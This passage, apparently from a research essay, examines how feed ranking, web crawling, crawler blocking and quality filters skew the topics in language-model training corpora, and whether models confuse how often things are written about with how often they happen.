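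Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. Participants mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that went slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but the algorithm weights them heavily, so they could have had a large influence. An angry reply would then lead the algorithm to show the user more posts like the one that provoked it, which would draw more angry replies.

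The evidence for this loop is thin. The individual-level data covered 961 reactions by 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, the analysis rests on about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, a university article about the study, overstates the findings by describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That might be true of some Democrats' replies, but not of likes or reposts.

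Better support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who had worked on the algorithm. X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Bier replied in a post on X. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favored replies, and wrote that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Bier said that X had changed this the month before by giving the reply predictor a 15-fold boost for posts by friends, and that the change cut ragebait (posts designed to make people angry) by an order of magnitude.

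The worked example shows how such a change could help. Suppose a friend posts about a new job, and the post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Under the old weights, it scores 0.37 and ranks below the insult, which scores 0.84. With the boost, a reply to a friend counts as much as 405 likes, so the friend's post scores 4.15 and ranks above the insult, whose score stays the same. But if the friend posts an insult, the boost also applies to the angry replies.

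Bier gave no data with the claim, so outsiders can't tell how large the reduction was or whether it lasted. All three studies of X's feed used data from 2023 and 2024, before this change, so their numbers may not describe the feed people see now.

### What ranking teaches people to post

The evidence so far concerns what users see, but a training corpus consists of what people write. A program that collects every public post gets the same text regardless of how a feed ranks it. Ranking can change such a corpus only if it changes what people post, or if a developer favors posts that ranking has made popular.

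Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking changes what people post. Ranked feeds show some messages to more people, and users notice which ones spread and write more like them. Over time this changes the information available to everybody, including people who never use the ranked feed. This would explain how ranking could do lasting damage even if experiments found little effect on individual users' beliefs.

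In the 2023 data from Gauthier and colleagues, the median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. This gap overstates what a poster can gain from the algorithm, because the algorithm selects posts that are already popular as well as making them more popular. Still, anyone who studies successful posts on X is mostly studying posts that the algorithm promoted.

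Clementson's article is a commentary, however, and the experiments on X and Meta's platforms can't test its main claim. When one user in an experiment switches to a chronological feed, everyone else keeps posting as before, so the supply of posts stays the same. Milli and colleagues note that if Twitter users had already learned to write angrier tweets because such tweets spread, the chronological feed would be angrier too, and their comparison of the two feeds would understate the algorithm's full effect. A better test would compare what people post before and after a platform changes its ranking for everyone. Researchers could do this with X's change to the weight on replies if X published the exact date and they could get the posts.

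Newsrooms provide some indirect support. Many earn money from clicks, and *The Effect of Monetary Incentives on Health Care Social Media Content* describes writers adopting clickbait to raise their employers' revenue. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* explains that clickbait headlines make people curious by withholding a key detail, often using a word such as "this" for something only the article reveals. Emotional words are also common. These habits suggest that professional writers respond to measured reactions, though they don't show how much of the response is due to ranked feeds rather than to advertising.

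People don't say they like what engagement ranking shows them. In *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar 2026), 203 adults rated mock social media posts that were either true or false and written either plainly or as clickbait. They said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, and even less likely if the post was clickbait. They also found clickbait less credible, and it reduced the credibility of true posts more than that of false ones. This suggests that a newspaper that puts a sensational headline on an accurate story makes people trust the story less.

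The answers don't show that clickbait fails. Participants predicted how they would respond to made-up posts, and the Twitter data on political tweets suggest that people often react to things they say they don't want. *The Effect of Monetary Incentives on Health Care Social Media Content* cites earlier research on health posts that found clickbait could increase engagement. The experiment asked about liking, commenting and sharing, but the main purpose of clickbait is to get a click. The publisher earns advertising money when a curious reader opens an article, even if the reader is disappointed and doesn't share it.

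The drop in engagement was also concentrated among people who knew more about how news media work. Suppose ninety out of a hundred readers dislike a sensational post and scroll past it, and the other ten reply. Its writer sees ten replies but no count of the readers who disliked it, so the next post is likely to be sensational too.

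## How a web corpus gets its mix of topics

A feed can show one post to a million people and another to ten, but a program that downloads web pages gets one copy of each. Most public training corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive whose crawler collects two to three billion web addresses a month (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*). Since the number of readers doesn't affect what the crawler collects, the feed's factor $r$ in the formula from the first section could be close to 1 for most crawled text.

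News coverage carries over more directly. Ten articles about a murder are ten pages, and a crawler may store all of them.

Adult websites show how loosely a crawl follows popularity. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) sorted the world's million most visited websites by content. Adult sites made up 20.3% of the top thousand but 3.7% of the full million, and a sample from Common Crawl contained proportionally less adult material than the full million. This may be partly because these sites hold a lot of video and little text.

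### How popularity can still get in

Popularity can affect a corpus in at least five other ways, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Route | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People write more about popular subjects | Clear for news coverage, untested for feeds |
| Crawlers visit well-linked sites first | Documented, but links aren't views |
| Extra copies of a page survive deduplication | Documented, but with unknown effects on topics |
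| Developers choose pages by users' votes | Documented in published recipes |
| Platforms sell their posts or train on them | Sales documented, use of popularity data unknown |

For feeds, the first route depends on the argument in the previous section that people learn from ranked feeds what to post.

Links matter because Common Crawl can't fetch everything. It ranks sites by harmonic centrality, which is high when a site is only a few clicks away from many other sites:

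$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links on a path from site $y$ to site $x$. A site that three others link to directly, and that ten more can reach in two clicks, scores $3 + 10/2 = 8$.

One viral story is unlikely to make much difference to the ranking of a newspaper that already has links from all over the web. The story may attract links from blogs and other newspapers, but the ranking applies to whole sites and changes slowly. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, compared rankings up to about 15 months apart and found correlations of at least 0.85.

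The crawler may not fetch all of a site, even if the site ranks well. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, estimated that one crawl in early 2024 skipped 58 million pages that a strict quality filter would have kept. These pages came disproportionately from news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that each site's skipped pages are as good as its fetched ones, which nobody has checked. If the estimate is roughly right, crawling reduces the amount of professional news in the archive.

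Ranking by links also seems to narrow the range of countries a crawl covers. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. When it visited the most central sites first, the pages came from 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk and .br), compared with 422 when it visited sites in random order.

Paris and colleagues found that a core of well-linked sites turns up in crawl after crawl, so combining several years of crawls produces many copies of the same pages. *CuraWeb* (2026), an English corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl, started with 184.9 billion documents and had 41.4 billion after exact copies were removed, which means each distinct document had appeared about four and a half times on average.

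Developers usually deduplicate, as CuraWeb's did, but this removes only text that matches or nearly matches other text. A good deduplication program keeps one copy of an agency report printed by fifty newspapers, but if fifty reporters each write their own account of the murder, it keeps all fifty. Deduplication therefore does little to offset the effect of many journalists covering the same story.

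The evidence on platforms' own posts is mostly about contracts. Reddit has licensed its data to OpenAI and Google for a reported $60–70 million each, according to *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026). The paper also points out that outsiders can't tell how much a given collection of text influenced a model. An AI company that licenses posts could favor the popular ones, ignore popularity, or use the posts for something other than pretraining.

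Klonick and DiResta also report that Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% to about 0.5% in August 2026. This drop is not evidence about training, because ChatGPT looks up the cited pages while it answers.

### Choosing pages by votes

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is the clearest case of popularity determining what a model is trained on. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*) trained it on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. They wanted pages that people had judged worthwhile, but paying people to check the web would have cost too much, so they took every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. They treated karma as a sign of whether other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny" (quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated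 Bibliography Item*).

WebText set a low threshold of 3 karma on Reddit and included each page that met it once, whether the page had 3 karma or 30,000. This excluded pages that Reddit's users had ignored and gave viral pages no extra weight.

OpenAI didn't release WebText, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines an open-source replica. In the replica, 1% of the 311,000 domains supplied 75% of the documents. The biggest sources were the BBC and the *Guardian*, with 1.5% of the documents each, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. News is clearly prominent. Gururangan and colleagues say mainstream news makes up the overwhelming majority of the replica, but their published figures don't establish this, since the ten largest sites together supply only about 11% of the documents.

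Reddit's users were disproportionately young and male. In a 2016 survey that Gururangan and colleagues cite, 71% were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. Votes on Reddit in those years therefore reflected what this group wanted to share.

Votes now tend to affect a corpus less directly. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced DataComp-LM, or DCLM, a project for comparing ways to filter the same pool of Common Crawl text. They trained a small classifier to tell good text from ordinary web text, using roughly 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, which served as negative examples. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written for training chatbots, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for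 Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the Reddit examples paired each question with its highest-karma answers.

The classifier then scored every document in the pool, and Li and colleagues kept the top 10%. A web page gets a high score by using words and pairs of words that are common in the positive examples, so it doesn't need any votes of its own. Votes for a clear explanation of why the sky is blue can therefore help a physics page that nobody on Reddit has seen.

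This kind of popularity is very different from engagement on X. Users of r/ExplainLikeImFive vote for answers to questions, and an insult aimed at the other party's voters wouldn't much resemble the highly voted answers. The votes also supply only part of the signal, since *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the positive examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4.

Li and colleagues made their choice because it gave better test results. Models trained on the filtered text averaged 41.0 on the project's main set of tests, compared with 37.5 when the positive examples were instead a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, similar to the mix OpenAI had used for GPT-3. With the Reddit-linked pages alone, the average was 34.7. In a separate comparison with smaller models, keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, another measure based on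 links, lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1.

A classifier that improves test scores can still misjudge individual pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports training one on the same kinds of examples. That classifier gave many well-written, informative texts a 0% chance of being high quality, and gave some nonsense 100%. One likely cause is that the negative examples were random web pages, many of which are good.

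Other developers have reused the DCLM classifier, so these choices have spread. IBM's *GneissWeb* corpus (2025) uses it as one of two such classifiers. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a classifier that looks for text similar to the questions in nine standard tests, and keeps a page if either score is high enough.

### Which news outlets block crawlers

A site can also be missing from a corpus because its owner opted out. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies in which those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did.

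In late summer 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Blocking was more common among popular sites, with 25.2% of the top thousand blocking GPTBot.

Blocking rates also differed by subject. More than 14% of entertainment sites and of news and politics sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites. If all sites were the same size, removing every blocking site from a corpus would reduce the amount of news relative to shopping by about a tenth, which is small compared with the effects of quality filters.

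Differences among news outlets were much larger. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Among politically neutral outlets, 58.0% blocked it, as did 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

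Each of these percentages is a share of the outlets in its group, so a tiny local site counts as much as the BBC. The paper doesn't give the size of the groups. All the ratings also come from a single website, so any quirk in how that site rates accuracy affects the whole comparison.

The political part of the result has some independent support. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. Of the sites that both parties shared, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with only about 7% of those shared mainly by one side. There was no such gap before ChatGPT came out. In September 2022, 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of partisan ones blocked Common Crawl's crawler. No similar check exists for the accuracy ratings.

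The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* block some other crawlers but admit OpenAI's. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti link this to licensing deals. Blocking therefore probably affects public corpora, and companies that can't afford licenses, more than it affects the richest developers.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared text from 2020 with text from 2025 in FineWeb, a cleaned and deduplicated English corpus made from Common Crawl. The share of tokens (words or fragments of words) from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Each of the two releases had more than 170 billion tokens, so this is a drop from roughly 800 million tokens to 450 million.

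The paper's figures for partisan text are harder to use. It reports that hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and hyperpartisan left-wing content from 18.9% to 22.4%. These can't plausibly be shares of all of FineWeb, because Wettig and colleagues found that only 7.9% of a similar corpus was about politics. They are probably shares of the text from rated outlets, but the paper doesn't specify this. Its Twitter-based measure gives a smaller rise in hyperpartisan text, from 27.7% to 31.0%, and its discussion section mentions increases of 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right between different periods. All of these figures show an increase, but the size varies.

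Blocking may not have caused the change, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that it did. GPTBot didn't exist in 2020, and sites began blocking it in the second half of 2023, so the comparison includes three years when other things could have changed the mix. FineWeb also uses pages collected by Common Crawl's crawler rather than OpenAI's, although sites that block one often block the other.

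The same study found no general decline in the quality of FineWeb. The share of its text that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then, whereas it should have fallen if informative sites were leaving. High-factual outlets lost almost half their share, but they had supplied less than half a percent of FineWeb to begin with. This loss could matter a good deal for what a model learns about current events, though it can hardly have changed the overall mix of subjects.

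### How quality filters change the mix

Finding out what a corpus is about requires sorting billions of pages by subject. Wettig and colleagues did this with a tool called WebOrganizer, which puts each page into one of 24 topics. They drew up the topics from existing web directories, then adjusted the definitions after seeing how a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B, applied them to sample pages.

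Wettig and colleagues trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the large Llama model's topic labels, because running the large model on every page would have been too expensive. The classifier learned first from a million pages labeled by a cheaper version of Llama, then from 80,000 labeled by the large one. They tested it on pages where the large model was at least 75% confident of the topic, which made up 86% of the test pages. The classifier agreed with the large model on 93.5% of these pages, and on at least 87% for every topic. These figures measure agreement between two models, and human readers might classify some pages differently.

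Each page gets one topic, even if it covers several. "Crime & Law" includes policing, but financial crime belongs to "Finance & Business", and geopolitics and social issues belong to "Politics". A report on a terrorist attack could reasonably go under crime or politics.

Wettig and colleagues applied the classifier to 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already gone through basic cleaning and deduplication. They then measured how the mix of topics changed when they used each of two popular quality filters to select the top 30 billion tokens. One was the DCLM classifier, and the other was the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. To build the FineWeb-Edu filter, its makers had a language model rate how educational sample pages were, then trained a smaller model to predict those ratings.

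| Topic | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Crime & Law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |

Each filter kept about 15% of the text overall, so these shares also show how likely text on each topic was to pass. The FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 3% of entertainment text ($0.15 \times 1.6 / 8.1$), a third of health text and well over half of science text. The DCLM filter kept about 24% of the text on politics.

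Even before filtering, this corpus had about twice as much text on health as on crime and law. By contrast, the news outlets that Our World in Data studied covered homicide and terrorism far more than heart disease and cancer. The categories don't match well, since "Health" also includes diet blogs and veterinary advice. But a web corpus contains a lot of text that news outlets didn't write, which seems to considerably dilute their emphasis on homicide. The FineWeb-Edu filter then widens the gap, leaving six and a half times as much text on health as on crime and law.

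WebOrganizer also sorts pages by format. The share of news articles fell from 9.0% to 6.7% with the FineWeb-Edu filter and to 3.9% with the DCLM filter. The share of essays, editorials and other long nonfiction, much of it by journalists, rose. The DCLM filter also raised the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4%. The larger share of politics under the DCLM filter therefore probably comes more from arguments and explanations than from daily news reports, although Wettig and colleagues don't report the formats of the political pages separately.

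The filters reduce sports or increase politics as a side effect, because a classifier judges a page by its words, and those depend heavily on the page's subject. For example, if two pages are equally well written but one explains how the kidneys work and the other describes an actor's wedding, a classifier that selects educational text will score the kidney page higher, because teaching material is more often about kidneys than about weddings. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring pages will therefore discard most of the wedding pages. The developer's documentation may describe this step as removing low-quality text, without mentioning that it also cut entertainment by four-fifths.

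Wettig and colleagues tested how much of the filters' benefit came from this change of mix. They copied the mix of topics and formats that each filter had produced, but picked pages at random within each combination of topic and format. They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on the resulting text and averaged their scores on nine tests. The mix alone reproduced 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's improvement over unfiltered text but 35% of the DCLM filter's, so the DCLM filter does more to pick out particular pages within a topic.

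The 84% depends on changing formats as well as topics. Copying FineWeb-Edu's topics alone reproduced only 29% of the average improvement, although it reproduced 55% on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many school and university subjects. The models were small and the tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so the results can't show whether a model trained on more politics would bring up politics more often.

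The definition of quality also depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues estimated which mix of topics would produce the best score on each of two tests. For MMLU, an exam-style test, the best mix raised science and technology from 4.1% to 26.3%. For HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, the best mix cut science and technology to 2.3% and raised home and hobbies from 5.9% to 16.5%. A developer who filters for exam performance will therefore get a corpus with more science and less gardening, even if they never decided that gardening was less important.

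Developers can instead set the mix of topics openly. They choose how much text they want on each subject, then apply the quality filter separately within each one, so that pages about sports are ranked only against other pages about sports. When Wettig and colleagues combined the FineWeb-Edu filter with a chosen blend of topics and formats, the average test score rose from 54.2% to 56.2%. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper about an open model, uses a version of this method. It sorts pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics and sets a share for each. Within each topic, it discards the worst 40% and repeats the best pages up to seven times.

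Developers generally choose the blend that gives the best test scores, so even openly chosen shares don't necessarily reflect how often things happen or how many people they affect. But when the choice is open, other people can see and criticize it.

### Subject matters more than writing

Gururangan and colleagues found that a supposed measure of writing quality could depend heavily on subject. They rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter from its published description, training it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a replica of WebText from random Common Crawl pages. WebText consists of pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts, so Reddit votes influenced what the filter treated as good writing, even among pages that no Reddit user had linked to.

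Researchers tried the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. For 10,000 of the opinion pieces, they compared scores by topic while holding length and the use of pronouns constant. Compared with pieces about food, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and pieces about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling the number of words added only 9 points.

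An experiment with exam essays separates subject from skill more clearly, because professional graders had already marked the essays. Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the graders' marks, and the essay question affected them far more. The filter scored essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are 67 points higher than essays on the question used for comparison.

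The filter was also poor at judging accuracy, giving similar scores to 9,900 articles from news sources rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from sources rated low. If crawler blocking removes reliable news from a corpus, a filter like this will therefore not compensate for the loss.

The filter also gave higher average scores to school newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas. Each difference was small. Newspapers scored about one point higher where the urban share of the population was 14 percentage points higher, and all the measured characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools. But small differences add up when a filter discards most of the web, and the text left for training a model will contain less local news from the underrepresented places.

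How a filter scores text about sports depends heavily on the examples it learned from. The GPT-3 filter learned partly from news sites, which write a lot about sports, and it scored sports highly. The FineWeb-Edu filter learned from ratings of educational value, and it cut sports and fitness from 7.3% to 1.5% of the text. Filters for harmful content, covered in a later section, change the mix further.

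### A corpus from 2026

The training data for *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model whose developers published the details of its training, is an example of how these choices combine. It contains about 450 billion tokens. Roughly 80% come from the web, through DCLM's filtered corpus and FineWeb-Edu, and the rest come from computer code, mathematics and scientific papers. The developers relied on the filters already applied to the two web corpora and did little further filtering.

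The mix of topics in the web text therefore depends on how much of it the developers took from each corpus. If each corpus supplied half, and the filters changed the topics as they did in WebOrganizer's sample, entertainment would make up 5.2% of the web text, down from 8.1% before filtering. Health would rise from 6.5% to about 11%, and politics from 7.9% to about 10.5%, while crime and law would fall from 3.1% to about 2.8%.

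Pages that appear in both corpora were not removed, so a page that passed both filters can enter the training data twice. Both filters increase the share of health, politics and science. Pages on those subjects are therefore much more likely to be repeated than a page about an actor's wedding, and this repetition probably increases their share somewhat further.

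## Whether models mistake what is written about for what is common

A topic's share of a corpus can differ greatly from how common it is in the world, but that alone doesn't make a model wrong about the world. Someone who reads only murder mysteries can still know that murder is rare. Researchers have partly answered whether language models learn from their training text to distinguish how often something is written about from how often it happens.

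Computational linguists use the term reporting bias for the tendency of text to mention the unusual and leave out the ordinary. (Media researchers use the term more narrowly, for what newsrooms choose to cover.) In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured this tendency with Google's counts of phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

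They also compared American crashes in 2006 with mentions of crashes in the same collection. The last column of this table adds representation ratios, with the number of crashes as the baseline.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Share of crashes | Share of mentions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 97.7% | 66.7% | 0.7 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.3% | 10.3% | 4.5 |
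| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 0.002% | 23.0% | about 12,000 |

Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although there were about 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash. Car crashes got the most mentions, so a program that ranked accidents by mentions would correctly put cars first but wrongly put planes ahead of motorcycles. The ratio for planes is too high, because people on the web write about plane crashes from any year and any country. But even if only 1% of the plane mentions were relevant, and all mentions of other crashes were, the ratio would be about 160.

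Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give listeners as much information as they need and no more. Writers don't usually say "the man with two legs", because readers assume a man has two legs. The other is that some subjects interest people more, as when news outlets favor murder over heart disease. Rarity alone isn't enough to get something written about, though. People hardly ever write about a scratch on the left arm, even though it may be less common than a pregnancy.

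A program that takes text at face value can draw absurd conclusions. Cyc, an early AI project to build a database of common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that time in its database were famous.

### Counting words and learning facts

A model that tracked only which words occur together would fully inherit reporting bias. Suppose a corpus contains these phrases about bananas (the counts are invented).

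| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "green banana" | 430 |
| "yellow banana" | 100 |
| "most bananas are yellow" | 20 |
| "most bananas are green" | 1 |

A program that matched each fruit with the color most often written next to it would answer that bananas are green. But a model that has learned what follows "most bananas are" would give yellow 20 times the probability of green, even though sentences with that phrase make up less than 4% of the total.

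Similarly, a language model can be trained on many murder stories and still give the right answer about the most common causes of death. A program that learned only from the newspapers Our World in Data studied, and judged frequency by counting words, would rank homicide far above heart disease. But a web corpus also contains health pages that name heart disease as the leading cause of death. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting "heart disease" after "the leading cause of death is" and "murder" after "police are investigating a", and the model can learn both because they are different contexts.

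Text also conveys ordinary facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" that they normally sleep every day. If somebody crashes a car into a tree "but wasn't hurt", the "but" suggests that drivers in such crashes often get hurt. To use these hints, a model has to learn more than which words appear near each other, and larger models are probably better at this.

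### Murder, breathing and bananas

Early language models did badly at distinguishing what is common from what is written about. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) estimated how often Americans do or experience about twenty things in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered. It compared these estimates with how often each thing appears in Google's phrase counts, and with the scores that three models gave the matching words after openings such as "The person is".

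People take about 660 million breaths in a lifetime, and about one death in 229 is a murder. In the phrase counts, murder was 8.5 times as frequent as breathing. RoBERTa, which was trained partly on web text, scored murder 9.7 times as high as breathing. The ratio was 4.6 for GPT-2 and 2.5 for BERT, which was trained partly on Wikipedia. Two of the three models were therefore less skewed than the text on this pair, but over all the actions, every model was further from real life than the phrase counts were. Shwartz and Choi measured this distance as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. It was 2.94 for the phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for each of the other two models.

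The murder scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted "killed" as a word for murder, and accidents kill people too. The bigger problem is that a model that has learned to predict text should continue "The person is" with whatever people usually write there, and people seldom write "breathing". A high score for "murdered" is therefore not an estimate of how often murder happens. These scores do affect what the model writes, though. When Shwartz and Choi asked for the result of a man turning on a faucet, one version of GPT-2 wrote that his blood sprayed everywhere. Two versions wrote that a man was arrested after he got a parking ticket.

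Colors make a cleaner test, because models can be asked directly which color is typical. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, had crowdworkers rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colors. "Green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, presumably because writers mention a banana's color mainly when it isn't yellow. Writers put a color before about 6% of mentions of objects that have one typical color, such as carrots, compared with 20% for objects that can be any color, such as shirts.

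Paik and colleagues tested 14 models trained only on text. The colors the models predicted matched the skewed frequencies in text more closely than they matched people's ratings. Models that had also learned from images did better.

A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the test to much larger models. One item looks like this:

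> It is known that most bananas have the color ___

On a nearly identical sentence, RoBERTa gave green the highest probability. The researchers calculated the probability the model gave each of the 11 colors and counted an item as correct if the most probable color was the crowdworkers' top choice. The table gives the accuracy for the 198 objects with a single typical color. The last column gives the accuracy when the model was first given five solved examples.

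| Source of the answer | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in books | – | 43.9% | – |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9% | – |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40.4% | – |
| GPT-3, smallest | about 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest | about 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

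Without examples, only the largest models clearly beat the word counts, but with five examples even the smallest PaLM model did. The comparison favors RoBERTa and GPT-2, because their figures come from the earlier study, which tried ten wordings for each object and kept the best result. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's mistakes and found only one clear error, a red picnic basket. The rest came from ambiguous questions or flaws in the dataset.

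The largest PaLM improved from 53% to 81% after seeing five solved items. Five items can't have taught it the colors of nearly 200 objects, so it must already have learned most of the colors, even though it often didn't give them when prompted with a bare sentence. A model's ordinary text can therefore be more biased than its answers to a well-posed question. Earlier models may have failed partly for the same reason, although examples didn't help the smallest GPT-3 at all.

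These models are now old, and a banana's color is an easy fact that many texts state outright. Judging how likely an event is can be harder. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models could tell possible events from impossible ones only with cues, such as the possible event being very typical or its words being closely related. Without those cues, their predictions did not reliably separate improbable events from impossible ones. The English tests had only 154 sentence pairs each, but the result suggests that some apparent knowledge of what is likely is knowledge of which words go together.

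### Press freedom in 180 countries

Reporting bias could also affect how models rate countries. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025), Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues gave the questionnaire behind the World Press Freedom Index to six models from the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. Reporters Without Borders compiles the index from experts' answers to the 117 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a country's broadcast licensing is transparent. The answers add up to a score between 0 and 100.

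All six models rated most countries as less free than the experts did. In the results section, the share of countries rated lower ranges from 71% for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT. The abstract puts the top of the range at 93%, which is Qwen's figure. This appears to be a mistake that leaves out ChatGPT and Gemini (96%). The average shortfall ranged from about 6 points for DeepSeek to 17 for ChatGPT.

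The models' ratings fell furthest below the experts' for the countries with the freest press. The gap grew by about 2.5 points for every 10 points higher the experts rated a country.

Loaiza and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in what gets published. Journalists in a free country can report threats to press freedom, so the training data contain a lot of criticism of that country. A dictatorship suppresses such reports, which makes its record look better than it is. If this is right, the models are treating the amount of published criticism as a measure of how bad things are. A program that counts words would make a similar mistake if it took green to be the normal color of bananas because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

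The explanation is plausible, but Loaiza and colleagues didn't test it. They didn't count critical articles in any corpus or change what a model was trained on, and at least three other causes could produce the same pattern.

One possible explanation is that the model is cautious. On a question with five options, the best answer scores 100 and the next best 75. Suppose a model agreed with the experts on everything, except that it never picked an answer as strong as "Yes, completely" and chose "Yes, somewhat" instead. It would give 75 instead of 100 to a country that deserved the best answer to every such question, but would not lower the score of a country that never deserved the best answer. This model would underrate nearly every country, and the freest ones most, without any influence from the news. Post-training could easily produce such caution.

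If ChatGPT's answers bunched toward the middle of the scale, it would also underrate the freest countries most. But bunching should raise the scores of the least free countries, so bunching alone can't explain why ChatGPT underrated 97% of all countries.

Finally, the index contains some error, since it consists mostly of experts' opinions. If the experts rate a country too generously, its index score goes up and so does the models' apparent shortfall, which links the two even if the models have no bias. The effect is probably small, but the study has no second index to check it against.

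The models' ratings of their developers' countries also suggest that published criticism doesn't fully explain the scores. Five of the six models rated that country more favorably than their general pattern predicted, and DeepSeek scored China nearly 20 points higher than the experts did. Loaiza and colleagues think post-training may have contributed to this. If post-training can raise one country's score, it could also lower the scores of others.

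Researchers could test the proposed mechanism by comparing countries that the experts rate as equally free. If the mechanism is right, the models should give lower scores to those with more published criticism of their press freedom, and should underrate a small free country only slightly if few people write about it.

### Death tolls that depend on the language

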